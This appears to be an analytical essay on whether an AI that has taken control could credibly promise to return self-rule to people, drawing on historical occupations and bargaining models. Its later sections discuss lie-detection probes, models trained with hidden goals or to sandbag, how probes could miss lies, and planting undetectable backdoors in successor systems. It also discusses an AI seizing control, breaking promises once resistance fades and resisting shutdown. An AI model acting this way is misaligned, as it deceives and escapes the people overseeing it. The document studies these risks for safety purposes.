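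It is hard to tell whether the pledges delayed resistance by Egyptians. By about 1900, a nationalist movement under Mustafa Kamil was campaigning to end the occupation, so the pledges did not satisfy everyone. They probably did more to keep foreign governments talking. The historian Niall Ferguson calls promising to leave and continually putting it off "willful hypocrisy", but he counts the occupation as a success because Britain secured the Suez Canal and, in his view, improved Egyptians' lives. Edelstein calls it a failure because it was long and costly and fed a nationalism hostile to Britain.

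### Cuba and the right to return

The United States made a more formal promise about Cuba. In 1898, as the country went to war with Spain over the island, Congress passed the Teller amendment. In it, Congress disclaimed any intention to control Cuba "except for the pacification thereof" and said the United States would leave the government to the Cuban people once the island was pacified. President William McKinley said military rule would last until Cuba was calm and had a stable government.

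These conditions were about as vague as Britain's, but American forces left in 1902. By 1900 a scandal in the Cuban postal service, trouble in the Philippines and a coming presidential election had led Congress and the administration to favour an early exit. Staying hurt American politicians in ways that Cubans themselves could not have.

Before leaving, however, the United States made Cuba accept the Platt amendment, which allowed American forces to intervene again if there was unrest. This gave the losers of a Cuban election a reason to cause unrest. Dissatisfied Liberals did so after the Moderate Party swept the 1905 elections, and the Americans returned in 1906 and stayed until 1909. They intervened again in 1912 and 1917.

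Edelstein rates the American promise to Cuba as not credible, despite the Teller amendment. That seems a little harsh, since the United States never annexed the island and ended its first occupation in less than four years. But Cuba's government could act freely only while the United States chose not to intervene. A controlling AI could similarly return every public office to people and keep the means to overrule the officeholders, which would not be self-rule in the sense used here.

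Cuba also offers a rare hint that promising self-rule reduces resistance. The United States took the Philippines from Spain in the same war, but it made no promise there like the Teller amendment, and American leaders openly debated annexation. Filipinos fought an insurgency that at its peak tied down about 70,000 American troops. The occupation of Cuba involved about 45,000 and met no comparable revolt. The two countries differed in many other ways, so the promise may explain only a little of this contrast.

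### Guarantees that came before annexation

Edelstein leaves out rulers that meant to stay, so we need other sources for cases in which a state guaranteed a country's independence and then annexed it. In Korea and the Baltic states, the guarantor promised that self-rule would continue after its troops arrived, rather than be restored later, but the reason for making the promise was similar.

Japan went to war with Russia in February 1904 and moved troops into Korea. Later that month it made Korea sign a protocol ("The World and Japan" Database, 1904). In Article III, Japan "definitively guarantee[d] the independence and territorial integrity" of Korea. Article I required Korea to place full confidence in Japan and take its advice on improving the administration. According to the Japanese archive JACAR, the protocol also lifted limits on Japanese military movements in the country (*Korea-Japan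 Protocol*, 1904).

Japan then took control of Korea in steps that each looked smaller than the loss of independence. In August 1904, the *Agreement between Japan and Korea, 1904* (in the same database) required Korea to employ a financial adviser recommended by Japan and to consult him on all financial matters. Japan made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910.

Some Koreans saw the danger immediately. In *Dokdo, the First Victim of Japan's Aggression Against the Korean Peninsula*, South Korea's foreign ministry quotes a protest against the protocol that said Korea was now independent "only in name" and had been given no date for the return of its sovereignty. Armed resistance became much larger after 1907, when Japan forced Korea to disband its army. The guarantee may have helped delay this growth in resistance, but the presence of Japanese troops could explain the delay just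 as well.

The Estonian case is easier to follow because Estonian officials kept a record of what the Soviet leaders told them. The *Minutes of the Soviet-Estonian Negotiations for the Mutual Assistance Pact of 1939*, published by the journal *Lituanus* (1968), begin with the Estonian foreign minister, Karl Selter, arriving in Moscow on 24 September to sign a trade treaty. The Soviet foreign commissar, Vyacheslav Molotov, instead demanded a military alliance and bases in Estonia, on the pretext that a Polish submarine had escaped from Tallinn, the Estonian capital.

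Molotov promised that Estonia would keep its government, parliament, army, foreign policy and economic system, and that the Soviet Union would not force communism on it. In the same conversation he asked Selter not to "compel" the Soviet Union to use force. When Selter returned three days later, ready to negotiate on the original terms, Molotov told him that an unknown submarine had sunk a Soviet ship. He now wanted to station up to 35,000 troops in Estonia, partly to protect its internal order.

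Selter answered that this would be a military occupation and make every assurance about sovereignty "a dead letter". Molotov telephoned Stalin, who came in and said the troops were only a wartime measure and would go home when the war ended. Selter bargained the number down to 25,000 and got them confined to the bases. The *Pact of Mutual Assistance Between the U.S.S.R. and Estonia*, which *Lituanus* also printed in 1968, says that its enforcement may not impair either country's sovereign rights, economic system or political structure. A confidential protocol allowed the 25,000 troops in Estonia for the duration of the war.

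Latvia and Lithuania signed similar pacts within two weeks. In June 1940 Soviet forces occupied all three countries, and in August the Soviet Union annexed them.

The Soviet leaders may never have meant what they told Selter. During the talks, Stalin was asking Germany to agree to an "immediate solution" of the Baltic problem, according to ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, a summary of German diplomatic papers. Earlier that month, he had asked a small Kremlin meeting what harm there would be in extending the socialist system to new territories, as the Bulgarian communist Georgi Dimitrov recorded in *The Diary of Georgi Dimitrov, 1933-1949*. He was talking about Poland, so the remark is only suggestive.

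Estonia did not fight, but probably not mainly because it trusted the promise. *Negotiating in the Kremlin* (Parming, 1968) points to Soviet displays of military strength before the talks. The minutes show the Estonian delegates privately concluding that they could hardly refuse without provoking the force that Molotov and Stalin had threatened. The assurances may still have mattered, because they let the delegates hope that the state would survive if they signed. Not all foreign observers were convinced, and Time's *Stalin Shackles* quotes a Swedish commentator who used that phrase for what Moscow was putting on the Baltic states.

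Fearon uses the example of Finland, which refused similar demands. The refusal led to a war that lasted from November 1939 to March 1940, and Finland lost territory but remained independent. Estonia had far fewer people and a more exposed position, so it might not have been able to do the same. But the pact made whatever chance of resistance it had in September much smaller, because thousands of Soviet soldiers had been inside the country for months by the time Soviet intentions were beyond doubt.

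### What carries over to an AI

Most of the pressures that brought occupiers home would not act on an AI. It would have no voters to answer to, so no election like the American one of 1900 would make staying in control a political liability. It also wouldn't necessarily tire of ruling. Edelstein describes great powers as often reluctant occupiers, who occupy a country because they have won a war and want to leave once the occupation proves expensive. An AI might instead need fewer resources to stay in control as it consolidated its power.

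A single AI that had overruled every government would also have no rival power to explain itself to. French pressure made British ministers keep explaining why Britain was still in Egypt, although it did not get Britain out. Several AI systems with different aims might watch one another somewhat as the Allies did in the Rhineland, but copies of one system that shared a goal probably would not.

Unlike those who promised self-rule in these cases, an AI would also presumably have no safe place to withdraw to, because its servers would be in the territory it was giving up. When the Americans left Cuba, they went back to a country that Cubans could not threaten. The risk in Goldstein's off-switch problem, that people might not keep to the terms once they had power, would therefore give an AI a motive to keep some control, which American troops in Havana did not have.

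The effect of dependence does apply to AI rule. Occupations succeeded in five of the seven cases where people wanted help with rebuilding, and failed in eleven of the thirteen where they did not need it. People who rely on an AI for electricity and medicine could be similarly slow to resist, whatever it intended. Edelstein also describes how a long occupation makes the occupied country dependent and gives the occupier interests to protect. American investments in Haiti became a reason for American forces to stay there. An AI that built factories and data centres while ruling temporarily would acquire similar interests.

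The problem of who judges the conditions would also arise with an AI, and would probably be worse. Outsiders could visit Egypt and judge for themselves whether it was stable. If an AI promised to step back once society was safe, and also produced the crime figures and the news, people might have no independent way to tell whether they had met the condition.

The lesson of the change from Gladstone to Salisbury is less clear. An AI might be more consistent than a succession of governments, because the same system could still be in charge when the promise fell due. But it might also change its goals, or hand power to a successor with different ones, faster than a country changes governments.

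The observer in the invented example, who starts out 20 percent confident that the promise is honest, should therefore not treat the departure of most of Edelstein's occupiers as a reason to raise that figure. Those countries had meant to leave from the start, and most were under pressure to do so from voters, budgets or rivals.

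## Whether the AI would have a reason to keep its word

An AI in control would probably not face the pressure from voters, budgets or rivals that pushed most occupiers to leave. It might still return power because it cared about keeping promises, or because keeping this one left it better off than breaking it.

### Honour and punishment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect neither reason to hold. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a young AI that people can still shut down. People consider letting it grow into a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in exchange for its promise to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that people would like.

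Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI would value promises for their own sake. They explain human honour as an evolutionary shortcut. A reputation for keeping promises brings benefits, but only much later, and natural selection does not easily produce genes that make people keep their word only when their reputation is at stake. A general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve, so people sometimes keep promises that they could safely break. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the different process that creates AI systems is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. An AI could keep promises as a deliberate strategy and stop when doing so no longer helped it.

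Humans also often break their word when they become much stronger than the other side. European powers drove Native Americans off land that treaties had left to them, once the tribes could no longer resist. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers rewarded their foreign supporters generously.

Fear of punishment can lead even an agent without a sense of honour to keep its word. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player may cooperate because the other can retaliate in the next round, but that reason disappears in the last round. An AI that nobody can punish is in effect in its last round with humanity, so it would not have this reason to keep a promise.

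*Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a page of the supplement, adds that people cannot tell an AI that will keep a deal from one that will not, so they would treat both the same way. An AI with inhuman aims would therefore gain nothing by being the kind that keeps its word. This could change if people learned to read an AI's code well enough to tell the two apart.

### A promise from an AI that already rules

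In Yudkowsky and Soares's case, people start with the power and lose it by accepting the deal, whereas an AI that promises to restore self-rule already has most of the power. By waiting, people give up the chance to resist while resistance might still work. They can therefore punish a broken promise at first, but they gradually lose that ability, which strengthens the argument that the AI has no reason to keep its word because no one can punish it.

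Yudkowsky and Soares compare a young AI's promise to one made by a four-year-old, which few adults feel obliged to keep. An AI that already has control has presumably done much of its maturing, so it may not change much between making the promise and having to keep it. But an AI that can modify itself could still change a lot in five years.

A promise to restore self-rule is in one respect harder to keep than a promise to give people resources. A superintelligence that gave people resources could still protect itself, but an AI that restored self-rule would also face Goldstein's off-switch problem.

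### The payoff in year one and in year five

The invented example can show how the AI's incentive changes. Permanent control is worth 100 to the AI, and an agreed return of power is worth 70. Suppose that people resist as soon as the AI breaks its promise. If they fail, the AI keeps everything, and if they succeed, it gets nothing. Breaking the promise is then worth 100 times the chance that resistance fails:

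- today, 100 × 0.60 = 60
- in five years, 100 × 0.85 = 85

The AI does better by returning power today, but in five years it will do better by keeping it, even though its goals stay the same. Keeping power becomes the better option once the chance of successful resistance falls below 30 percent. If that chance drops by five percentage points a year, this happens after two years, probably before the most important stages of the handover.

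An AI could therefore make a promise sincerely and still break it when the time comes to keep it. It might not foresee how much stronger it will become, or it might give too much weight to the current odds.

A more far-sighted AI would see the change coming. For it, having people wait on a promise that it can later break is worth about 85, an irreversible return of power is worth 70, and a revolt now is worth 60. If people will wait for any AI that makes the right promise, it has no reason to bind itself. But if they would revolt without a binding promise, even a selfish AI would rather make one. This is how Yudkowsky and Soares's point about treating AIs that keep their promises and AIs that break them alike applies to an AI that already rules.

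The figure of 60 is also too low if people might not react to a breach. If there is only an even chance that they would notice and act, resistance would succeed with a probability of 0.5 × 0.40, or 20 percent, and breaking the promise today would be worth 80. At today's odds, the AI has reason to keep its word only if the chance of a response is above 75 percent. By year five, even a certain response would not give it reason to do so.

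The value of 70 depends partly on what people would do with their restored power. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that has not yet taken control and can either live with a risk of shutdown or give up some reward to seize power. In his numerical example, the AI values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous one's. Its future is worth 100 units with no risk of shutdown and about 50 with a 1 percent risk at every step. The model is very simple, and takeovers in it always succeed, but it suggests that an AI could lose a lot by restoring self-rule even if the resulting risk of shutdown were small. With the same discounting, and even if the AI gave up nothing else, returning power could be worth 70 only if the risk per step were below about 0.4 percent.

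People could therefore give the AI more reason to keep its promise by convincing it that they would not destroy it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares and argues that cooperation between people and AI could be stable. But it finds that current AI development meets none of its three conditions for such cooperation. Even developers cannot see what AI systems are aiming at, and the systems have no reason to believe that people are looking after their welfare and no way to deal with people who break an agreement.

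### Shifting power

Under Powell's general rule, a party that is growing stronger can hand its rival everything it has now. For later periods, it can credibly promise only what would be left after it took as much as its greater strength could win. If the total is less than the rival could get by fighting today, the rival fights. This happens when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by avoiding a fight.

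By year five, the AI in the example has reason to accept only terms worth at least 85 to it. A full return of power would be worth 15 less than that, so the AI couldn't credibly promise one. It could still credibly promise a smaller return, perhaps one that left it in charge of infrastructure. As the AI consolidates power, it can credibly offer less, even if the wording of its promise stays the same.

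Powell's model of preventive war also shows when people would do better to fight now. Suppose that fighting destroys a fixed fraction of everything in dispute, whoever wins. With the example's odds and the same δ as before, people would do better to fight now if fighting destroyed less than about 14 percent of the total, even if the AI would otherwise give them everything for the first five years. Under Fearon's formula, people would do better to fight even if fighting destroyed much more, because in his version the stronger side dictates the later terms and takes everything that peace saves from destruction. His version seems closer to the position of a controlling AI.

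Large shifts may be less common than these models suggest. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that his condition seems to require a very large shift, and that a side losing power can often respond by spending more on arms and less on consumption. People under a controlling AI would probably be less able to do this than a state is.

A more direct objection is also that the two sides could negotiate over the sources of their power. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that, in its model, shifts in power never lead to war if the two sides can do this. States do it when they create demilitarised zones or abandon arms programmes. The AI in the example could likewise limit the number of its robots and leave more of the data centres within human reach. If this kept the chance of successful resistance above 30 percent, returning power would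 still be the AI's best choice in year five. An AI that wanted people to have good reason to trust it should welcome such a limit. But the model assumes that both sides have complete information, and people may not know how many robots the AI has.

Peaceful behaviour in the meantime is much weaker evidence. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell imply that a rising state wants peace, because peace lets its power grow. Monteiro and Debs think this fits some history badly, since Germany and Japan entered the Second World War while they were still weak and rising. Still, an AI planning to break its promise in year five would have good reason to behave peacefully until then.

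### Why elites gave up power as well as money

In the nineteenth century, the British elite repeatedly extended the vote to poorer people, who were then likely to tax the elite more heavily. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why the elite did not just promise to share its wealth instead.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can always overthrow it, but a revolt is worthwhile only in some periods. The elite pays the poor when a revolt threatens and stops when the danger passes. A promise of regular payments is therefore worth little if threats are rare. If revolt is a real danger in one year out of ten, the poor can count on this year's payment and about a tenth of the later ones. If that is not enough to prevent a revolt, the elite gives them the vote, so that they can set taxes themselves in quiet years too.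 Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) write in a later book that political institutions settle who benefits today and also regulate who will hold power in future.

British history fits this account fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The reform followed two decades of unrest and left most people still unable to vote. When Lord John Russell tried to extend the vote again in the 1850s, the House of Commons was largely hostile because it saw no need. The next extension came in 1867, after an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalries within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed. They have also corrected their paper's central formal result, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, so the general argument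 deserves more weight than its exact conditions.

If an AI in control gave people food, medicine and safety, these would resemble the elite's payments. An AI that cared nothing for people would have reason to keep providing them only while it needed or feared people. If people's ability to resist is fading, they should ask for power now and put little value on promises of good treatment later.

In the model, frequent threats of revolt make promised payments credible, so the elite can keep its power. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state without extending the vote. People who could threaten a controlling AI indefinitely might similarly secure good treatment without regaining self-rule.

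This argument only partly applies to an AI, because the model assumes that the elite cannot take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by arguing that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. Excluding them might not be difficult for an AI that controlled communications and the power supply.

### Reasons that might outweigh the gain from breaking the promise

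In year five, breaking the promise is worth 15 more to the AI than keeping it. If resistance later became hopeless, the difference would be 30. Other reasons to keep the promise would have to make up this difference. The table tests four such reasons, all with invented values.

| Case (all figures illustrative) | Value of keeping | Value of breaking in year five | Value of breaking if resistance is hopeless |
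|---|---|---|---|
| No further reason to keep it | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| Returning power costs a rich AI only 5 | 95 | 85 | 100 |
| A successful breach loses human work worth 20 | 70 | 68 | 80 |
| Any breach loses the trust of other agents, worth 20 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| The AI values keeping its word at 20 | 90 | 85 | 100 |

Any one of the four reasons is enough for the AI to keep its promise in year five if resistance has even a 15 percent chance of success, but none is enough on its own if resistance is hopeless. The reasons can also add up. An AI that valued keeping its word at 20 and would lose trust worth another 20 by breaking it would keep its promise even if nobody could resist.

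The case that a rich AI would keep its word is strongest if people mainly want a good standard of living. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models how people and AI might divide resources that AI has made more productive. If AI made resources a hundred times more productive, people with 1 percent of them would be as well off as before AI. Mohseni also cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them.

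However, Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI may also get more out of each unit of resources, so giving up even a small share could still be a significant sacrifice. He finds that an AI with such insatiable goals would leave people as well off as before only if it were almost perfectly aligned with them. The larger problem is that restoring self-rule would require the AI to give up control as well as resources. A rich AI might willingly pay people generous incomes and restore local government but refuse to let them decide whether it should keep running.

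An AI has a more dependable reason to keep its word while it needs human cooperation. Suppose people need 10 percent of all resources to be as well off as before AI, and that this share is also enough to keep them working. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about them will agree to this share only if it could produce less than 90 percent of its full output without them. Once it can produce its full output alone, people get their 10 percent only if they could destroy more than 10 percent of that output. These results concern living standards, and self-rule would presumably require more leverage. Whether the AI would still need people when a five-year promise came due depends on whether Lee or Cotra is right about robotics.

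The controlling AI might keep its promises to protect its reputation if it wanted the trust of other powerful agents, such as AI systems with different goals. But those agents would have to treat a broken promise to people as a sign of how the AI would treat them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might not, comparing a superintelligence to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics, because they can tell whether a car works, and dishonest with everyone else. Two superintelligences that could examine each other's reasoning could make reliable deals regardless of how badly either had treated people. Reputation would be a better safeguard if the other agents also cared about human self-rule, or if the agents were less able to examine each other's reasoning.

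Training might also have left the AI with some regard for promises. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement concedes that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this regard to break down or turn into something strange as systems become much more capable, just as appetites shaped by evolution led humans to like ice cream. Nobody has tested this prediction on a superintelligence. Any scruples the AI had did not stop it from taking control against people's interests, but it might still care about explicit promises, particularly if it had never promised not to take over.

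This regard would also have to last. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants in which those that keep more resources for themselves spread faster. Aligned variants survive in the long run only if something reliably penalises the others. If a controlling AI consisted of many changing copies, the copies most willing to keep the promise might be a minority by year five unless the AI policed the others.

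### What an honest promiser would want

An AI that valued human power for its own sake would not be tempted to break a promise to restore human self-rule. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) works out what such an AI might aim for. The paper measures a person's power by how many different goals that person could reliably achieve. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. The AI tries to increase human power over the long term and gives most weight to those who have least. With one setting of the formula, if eight people have one bit each, no gain for seven of them can justify taking the eighth person's only bit.

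An AI like this would prefer returning power to keeping it permanently, so its choice would not depend on whether people could still resist. It probably would not have taken power against people's interests to begin with. It is mainly useful as a comparison for an AI that claims to want people to govern themselves.

Heitzig and Potham show in a simple model that this AI would choose to make binding commitments, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. An earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), gives the AI a stronger incentive, because it assumes that people prepare for the worst action it has not ruled out. It can therefore increase their power by ruling out harmful actions. In the example, a selfish AI would bind itself only if people would otherwise refuse to wait, while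 an honest one would want to do so without pressure.

Some of the honest AI's behaviour might still look suspicious. In another of Heitzig and Potham's simple models, it usually lets people pause it but prevents them from destroying it, since destruction would permanently end its help. It may refuse even a pause if people rely on it heavily or seem too likely to use the pause button. Heitzig and Potham also warn that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more of their goals.

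In the invented example, the AI runs the grid that hospitals depend on. An honest AI might therefore want to delay the last stage, which would give people an independent way to shut it down, and a dishonest AI could give the same reason for delaying. It would be more reassuring if the AI were also helping people to run the grid without it. But even an AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective might not do that, since they say that making people less dependent on it would require a further change to its design.

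## Whether humans could verify the AI's intentions

An AI with Heitzig and Potham's objective and an AI that meant to keep power permanently could both delay the last stage of the handover and give the same reason. To tell them apart, people would need to know what the AI intends. They could look for evidence in the computations that produce its words or in its record of keeping earlier promises.

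### What lie-detecting probes measure

Before a language model produces its next word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. One of their simpler tools is a probe, a small program that they train on activations from statements they have already labelled as honest or dishonest. The probe can then score new statements for honesty.

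*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results so far. The researchers trained probes on 152,980 transcripts to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. In one test, an AI agent did an ordinary computer task while also following instructions to complete a hidden one. After each action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, then filled in both "Yes" and "No" as answers and compared the probe's scores for the two. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen guilty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The best probes scored 98.7 percent on one set of tasks and 98.0 percent on another, slightly ahead of the best AI monitors that saw only the agent's actions (97.7 and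 97.6 percent).

Another of their tests comes closer to a false promise. It used eight versions of a model that researchers had trained to pursue a secret goal and deny having it. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each version about its own goal and about goals it did not have. True and false denials could have the same wording, so reading them was not enough to tell them apart. The probes scored between 90.4 and 99.7 percent on five versions, 81 and 83 percent on two more, and 63 percent on one that was supposed to do badly at mathematics on purpose. That version may not have believed it had the goal, since the score rose to 93 percent once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour.

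The version with the 99.7 percent score secretly steered business customers towards a fictional company. When it denied this to them, the probe caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the honest denials. The model had learned to behave normally with customers on a free plan, and the probe caught only 2 percent of its false denials to them, no more than its rate of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopted for free customers in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. An AI that promised self-rule in year one might likewise show no trace of behaviour that would appear only in the circumstances of year five.

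### What a clean result is worth

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many lies, because its users have to set a threshold that doesn't flag too many honest speakers. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 97.9 percent for detecting falsification by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent. Lies are easier to detect in some other material. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which a model played deceptive characters, and the probe caught 86.7 percent of the lies at a 1 percent false alarm rate.

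In the invented example, the observer starts out 20 percent confident that the promise is honest. The table shows how much a probe's result should change that confidence, on the generous assumption that the probe works as well on the promise as it did in each experiment.

| Error rates taken from | Lies caught | False alarms | Belief after no alarm | Belief after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, business customers | 94% | 2% | 80% | 0.5% |
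| *AgentDecept*, looser alarm | 56.8% | 2% | 36% | 0.9% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter alarm | 18.9% | 1% | 23% | 1.3% |
| Hidden goal, free customers | 2% | 2% | 20% | 20% |

In three of the four cases, an alarm would be almost conclusive evidence of a lie, but the absence of an alarm is reassuring only if the probe catches almost every lie. The observer would also not know which case applied. Repeating the question a thousand times would not help much, since a probe that misses a lie because the relevant side of the AI is inactive would probably miss it every time.

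Even the 80 percent figure covers only the AI's current intentions. An AI that passed the test honestly in year one could still have reason to keep power in year five.

### Lies on request and lies of the AI's own

Researchers know these error rates because they arranged the lies themselves. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to check a detector of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They mention a dog that misleads its owner by whining as if it needed the toilet and then playing in the garden. The dog may only have learned that whining opens the door, whereas a poker player who bluffs is trying to influence what the opponent believes. A model's false statement could be like either case. A model that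 researchers tell to play a liar may be following instructions in a fiction without trying to deceive anyone.

This ambiguity seems to affect results. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) scored 94 percent on one model and 98 percent on a larger one. It separated truthful answers from lies the researchers had requested almost perfectly, but it could barely detect lies that models told without being asked to. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that some probes could detect which instruction a model had received even when its reply stated nothing true or false, so such probes may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

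Nobody would order a controlling AI to lie, so a probe of this sort might find nothing. But Hollinsworth and colleagues found some evidence that probes can detect lies nobody asked for. They tested models developed in China on 90 politically sensitive questions, which the models often answered falsely without anyone in the conversation telling them to. Every type of probe scored at least 98 percent on all but the smallest model. However, another AI could label those answers by comparing them with known facts, and nobody can label a promise about year five that way until year five.

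Deception also does not require lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when they have in effect trained it to spot lies. A controlling AI could sincerely promise to return power "once society is stable" while planning to decide for itself what counts as stable. British governments did much the same in Egypt. A probe trained to spot lies would miss this kind of deception because the AI would believe what it said.

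### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have worked out what would become possible if each side could read the other perfectly, starting from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement's version, two prisoners each serve two years if both stay silent and three if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves four. Each prisoner serves less time by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve three years.

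Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before choosing. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would end the cooperation.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a sturdier program called FairBot. It looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem likely to get stuck, each waiting for the other. They cooperate because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the derivation, which goes roughly as follows:

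1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □P mean "there is a proof of P".
2. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of P. Anyone who reads its code can therefore prove that □P implies P.
3. Löb's theorem says that if a suitable formal system can prove that □P implies P, it can also prove P.
4. So a proof of P exists, each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. A program written to cheat would gain nothing, because FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too, so the program would serve three years instead of two.

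People could apply the same rule to a controlling AI by agreeing to wait only if they could prove that it would return power. In the invented example, even a selfish AI would then prefer being provably reliable (a payoff of 70) to facing an immediate revolt (60).

Humans might not need full proof of the AI's intentions. Suppose they had a test of what the AI would do in year five, the test never flagged an honest AI, and people would revolt whenever it flagged one. An AI that planned to break its promise would get 60 if the test detected it and 85 if not. If the test detected such an AI with probability d, the plan would be worth 85 − 25d on average, which is less than the 70 from keeping the promise once d is above 0.6. A test that detected two thirds of future promise-breakers would therefore give even a selfish AI a reason to become one that kept its word.

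No existing test can predict whether an AI will keep its promise after five years of change. The probes detect only what a model believes now. FairBot can reason about its opponent because the opponent is a short program with fixed code. The If Anyone Builds It supplement adds that no known theorem is both provable for an AI acting in an unfamiliar world and strong enough to guarantee that the AI will treat people well. Even if an AI understood people perfectly and could predict whether they would wait, this would not protect them if they could not predict the AI's behavior too.

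### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Cryptography gives another reason to doubt that inspection could ever be complete. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a system behave differently when it receives a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can sometimes plant a backdoor that nobody else could feasibly find.

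Their more general result applies when inspectors can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs. It relies on digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key mark a message so that others can check the mark but cannot forge it. The trainer builds a signature check into the model, which answers normally unless an input carries a valid signature, in which case it gives whatever answer the trainer wants. An inspector would have to forge a signature to find the trigger by testing.

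Their other result applies when inspectors can see everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the training data. It holds for certain methods that learn from randomly generated features and are much simpler than modern language models. The trainer can follow the required method on the required data and tamper only with the random numbers.

Both results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Both assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, and that a dishonest party does the training. A controlling AI that trained its own successors could be that party. It could plant a rule in a successor to keep every promise until a particular signal arrived, and people might test the successor for years without finding anything wrong. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that such a rule could stay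 hidden in a large language model from people who could see all its weights, or that deception arising by accident in training would be equally hard to find.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels on training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger by running the same training procedure on them. But the defender must first obtain those examples, and a controlling AI might never show its trigger before the day it used it. The proof also doesn't cover an AI that wrote its successor's weights directly or chose the random numbers used in training. People would be safer if they did the training and chose the random numbers themselves, but a controlling AI would have to allow that.

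### Inspection tools supplied by the AI

After a takeover, the AI might be the only party able to build good inspection tools. The If Anyone Builds It supplement considers an AI that offers people software and theories for checking whether it is lying. A modestly capable AI might be wrong about what it would later choose, while a very capable one could probably build a tool that showed people the answer it wanted them to see. Similarly, an AI clever enough to design robust safeguards could also leave itself a way around them.

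Researchers already depend on AI systems to check AI systems. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 percent of the labels in their training data are wrong, based on the judgement of another model, Claude Fable 5. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the replies of five models, including itself. The paper reports GPT-6.1 Sol's results separately for this reason, but the human labels used as a check covered only the other four models. Relying on AI judges is a reasonable way to save effort in a study of chatbots, but it would be a serious weakness in an inspection of a controlling AI, which would have a motive to pass.

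People could keep probes they had built before the takeover and run them on computers the AI had never touched. This would help somewhat, but a probe works on the activations of a particular model, so people would need new examples of the controlling AI being honest and dishonest, and the AI would supply those examples. If it had access to the probe, it might also train itself to pass it. People would also have to know that the activations came from the system in charge, which depends on separate checks of the hardware and of any copies of the AI.

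### Promises made for a successor

Even if the AI passed a test with a tool people could trust, the result would apply only to the system that made the promise, and a different system might be in charge when the promise fell due. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that a weaker AI may sincerely want to bind its more capable successor but be unable to. People would have to work out how the successor would decide, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is far harder than finding out whether the present AI believes its own promise.

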